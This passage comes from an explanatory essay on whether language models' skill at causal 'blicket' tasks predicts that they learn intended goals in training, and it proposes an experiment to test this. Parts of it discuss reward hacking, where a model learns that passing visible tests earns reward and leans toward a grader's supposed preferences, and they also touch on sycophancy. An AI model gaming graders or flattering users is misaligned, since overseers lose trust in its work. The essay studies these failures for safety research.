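The calculated answer isn't a perfect standard either. Dettki gave models and people tasks in which two causes can produce the same effect. Learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely, as in backwards blocking. People adjusted less than the usual calculation requires, but most of the models didn't share that bias. The models followed rules more strictly, while people seemed to allow for unmentioned causes. Allowing for them is a mistake if the task has only two possible causes, but it is often sensible in real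 life.

It is therefore best to calculate the correct answer from assumptions stated in the task, such as how common blickets are and whether the machine is reliable. Children's results are still a useful guide to which controls are necessary and which mistakes to expect.

### From inference in a prompt to trained goals

None of the experiments described so far directly tests whether a model that passes every blicket task, with new names, new stories and consistent answers, is more likely to learn the intended goal from training. That would require measuring both blicket performance and the learned goal in the same models. Some of the experiments give indirect evidence.

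One reason to expect a connection is that how a model interprets a training example can affect what it learns from it. Wichers and colleagues included an interpretation in the training prompt, which made their model less sycophantic after training. A model that is good at causal inference might come up with a useful interpretation itself, such as that the user's request, rather than the tests, explains why a draft earned a reward. This seems most plausible for models that reason in writing before they act, because training then rewards the reasoning along with the action.

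The results of Warstadt and colleagues also fit this view. Models trained on more text needed fewer separating examples to switch to grammar, the intended feature. The simpler explanation is that the extra text taught them more grammar, though it may well have improved their causal inference too.

The case against a connection starts with the fact that training adjusts a network's weights to increase reward, whether or not the network could have explained where the reward came from. If the intended cause and the correlate always appear together in training, even a perfect causal learner needs a bias or prior knowledge to choose between them, and blicket tasks use made-up objects to keep prior knowledge out.

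Better causal inference could make matters worse, because a good causal learner finds out what actually produces reward, and that may not be what the designers intended. If a company's grader runs only the visible tests, passing those tests causes the reward, and a model that learns this has made the correct causal inference. The o3 results of Højmark and colleagues are concerning because the grader's supposed preferences came to matter more during reinforcement learning. That experiment didn't measure causal skill, so it can't show that better inference was responsible.

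On balance, a high score on blicket tasks is most likely to be connected to learning the intended goal when training includes some examples that separate the intended cause from its correlate, the reward follows the intended cause, and the model reasons about its task during training. When these conditions don't hold, a high score gives little reason to expect that the model learned the intended goal.

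Changing causal skill directly would test this better than comparing strong and weak models, which differ in many ways besides causal skill. A researcher could take identical copies of one model and train half on varied causal puzzles, including AND rules and unreliable machines, and the other half on an equal number of puzzles about something else. She would then use new cover stories to check that only the first group had improved at causal inference. Next, she would give both groups the same training the coding assistant received, with 30 separating examples in 10,000, and compare their choices on the four kinds of draft.

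She would need nearly 30 copies in each group to measure the difference to within 10 points, if the copies varied as much as in the invented results for the coding assistant. With five copies in each group, the margin of error would be about 27 points either way.
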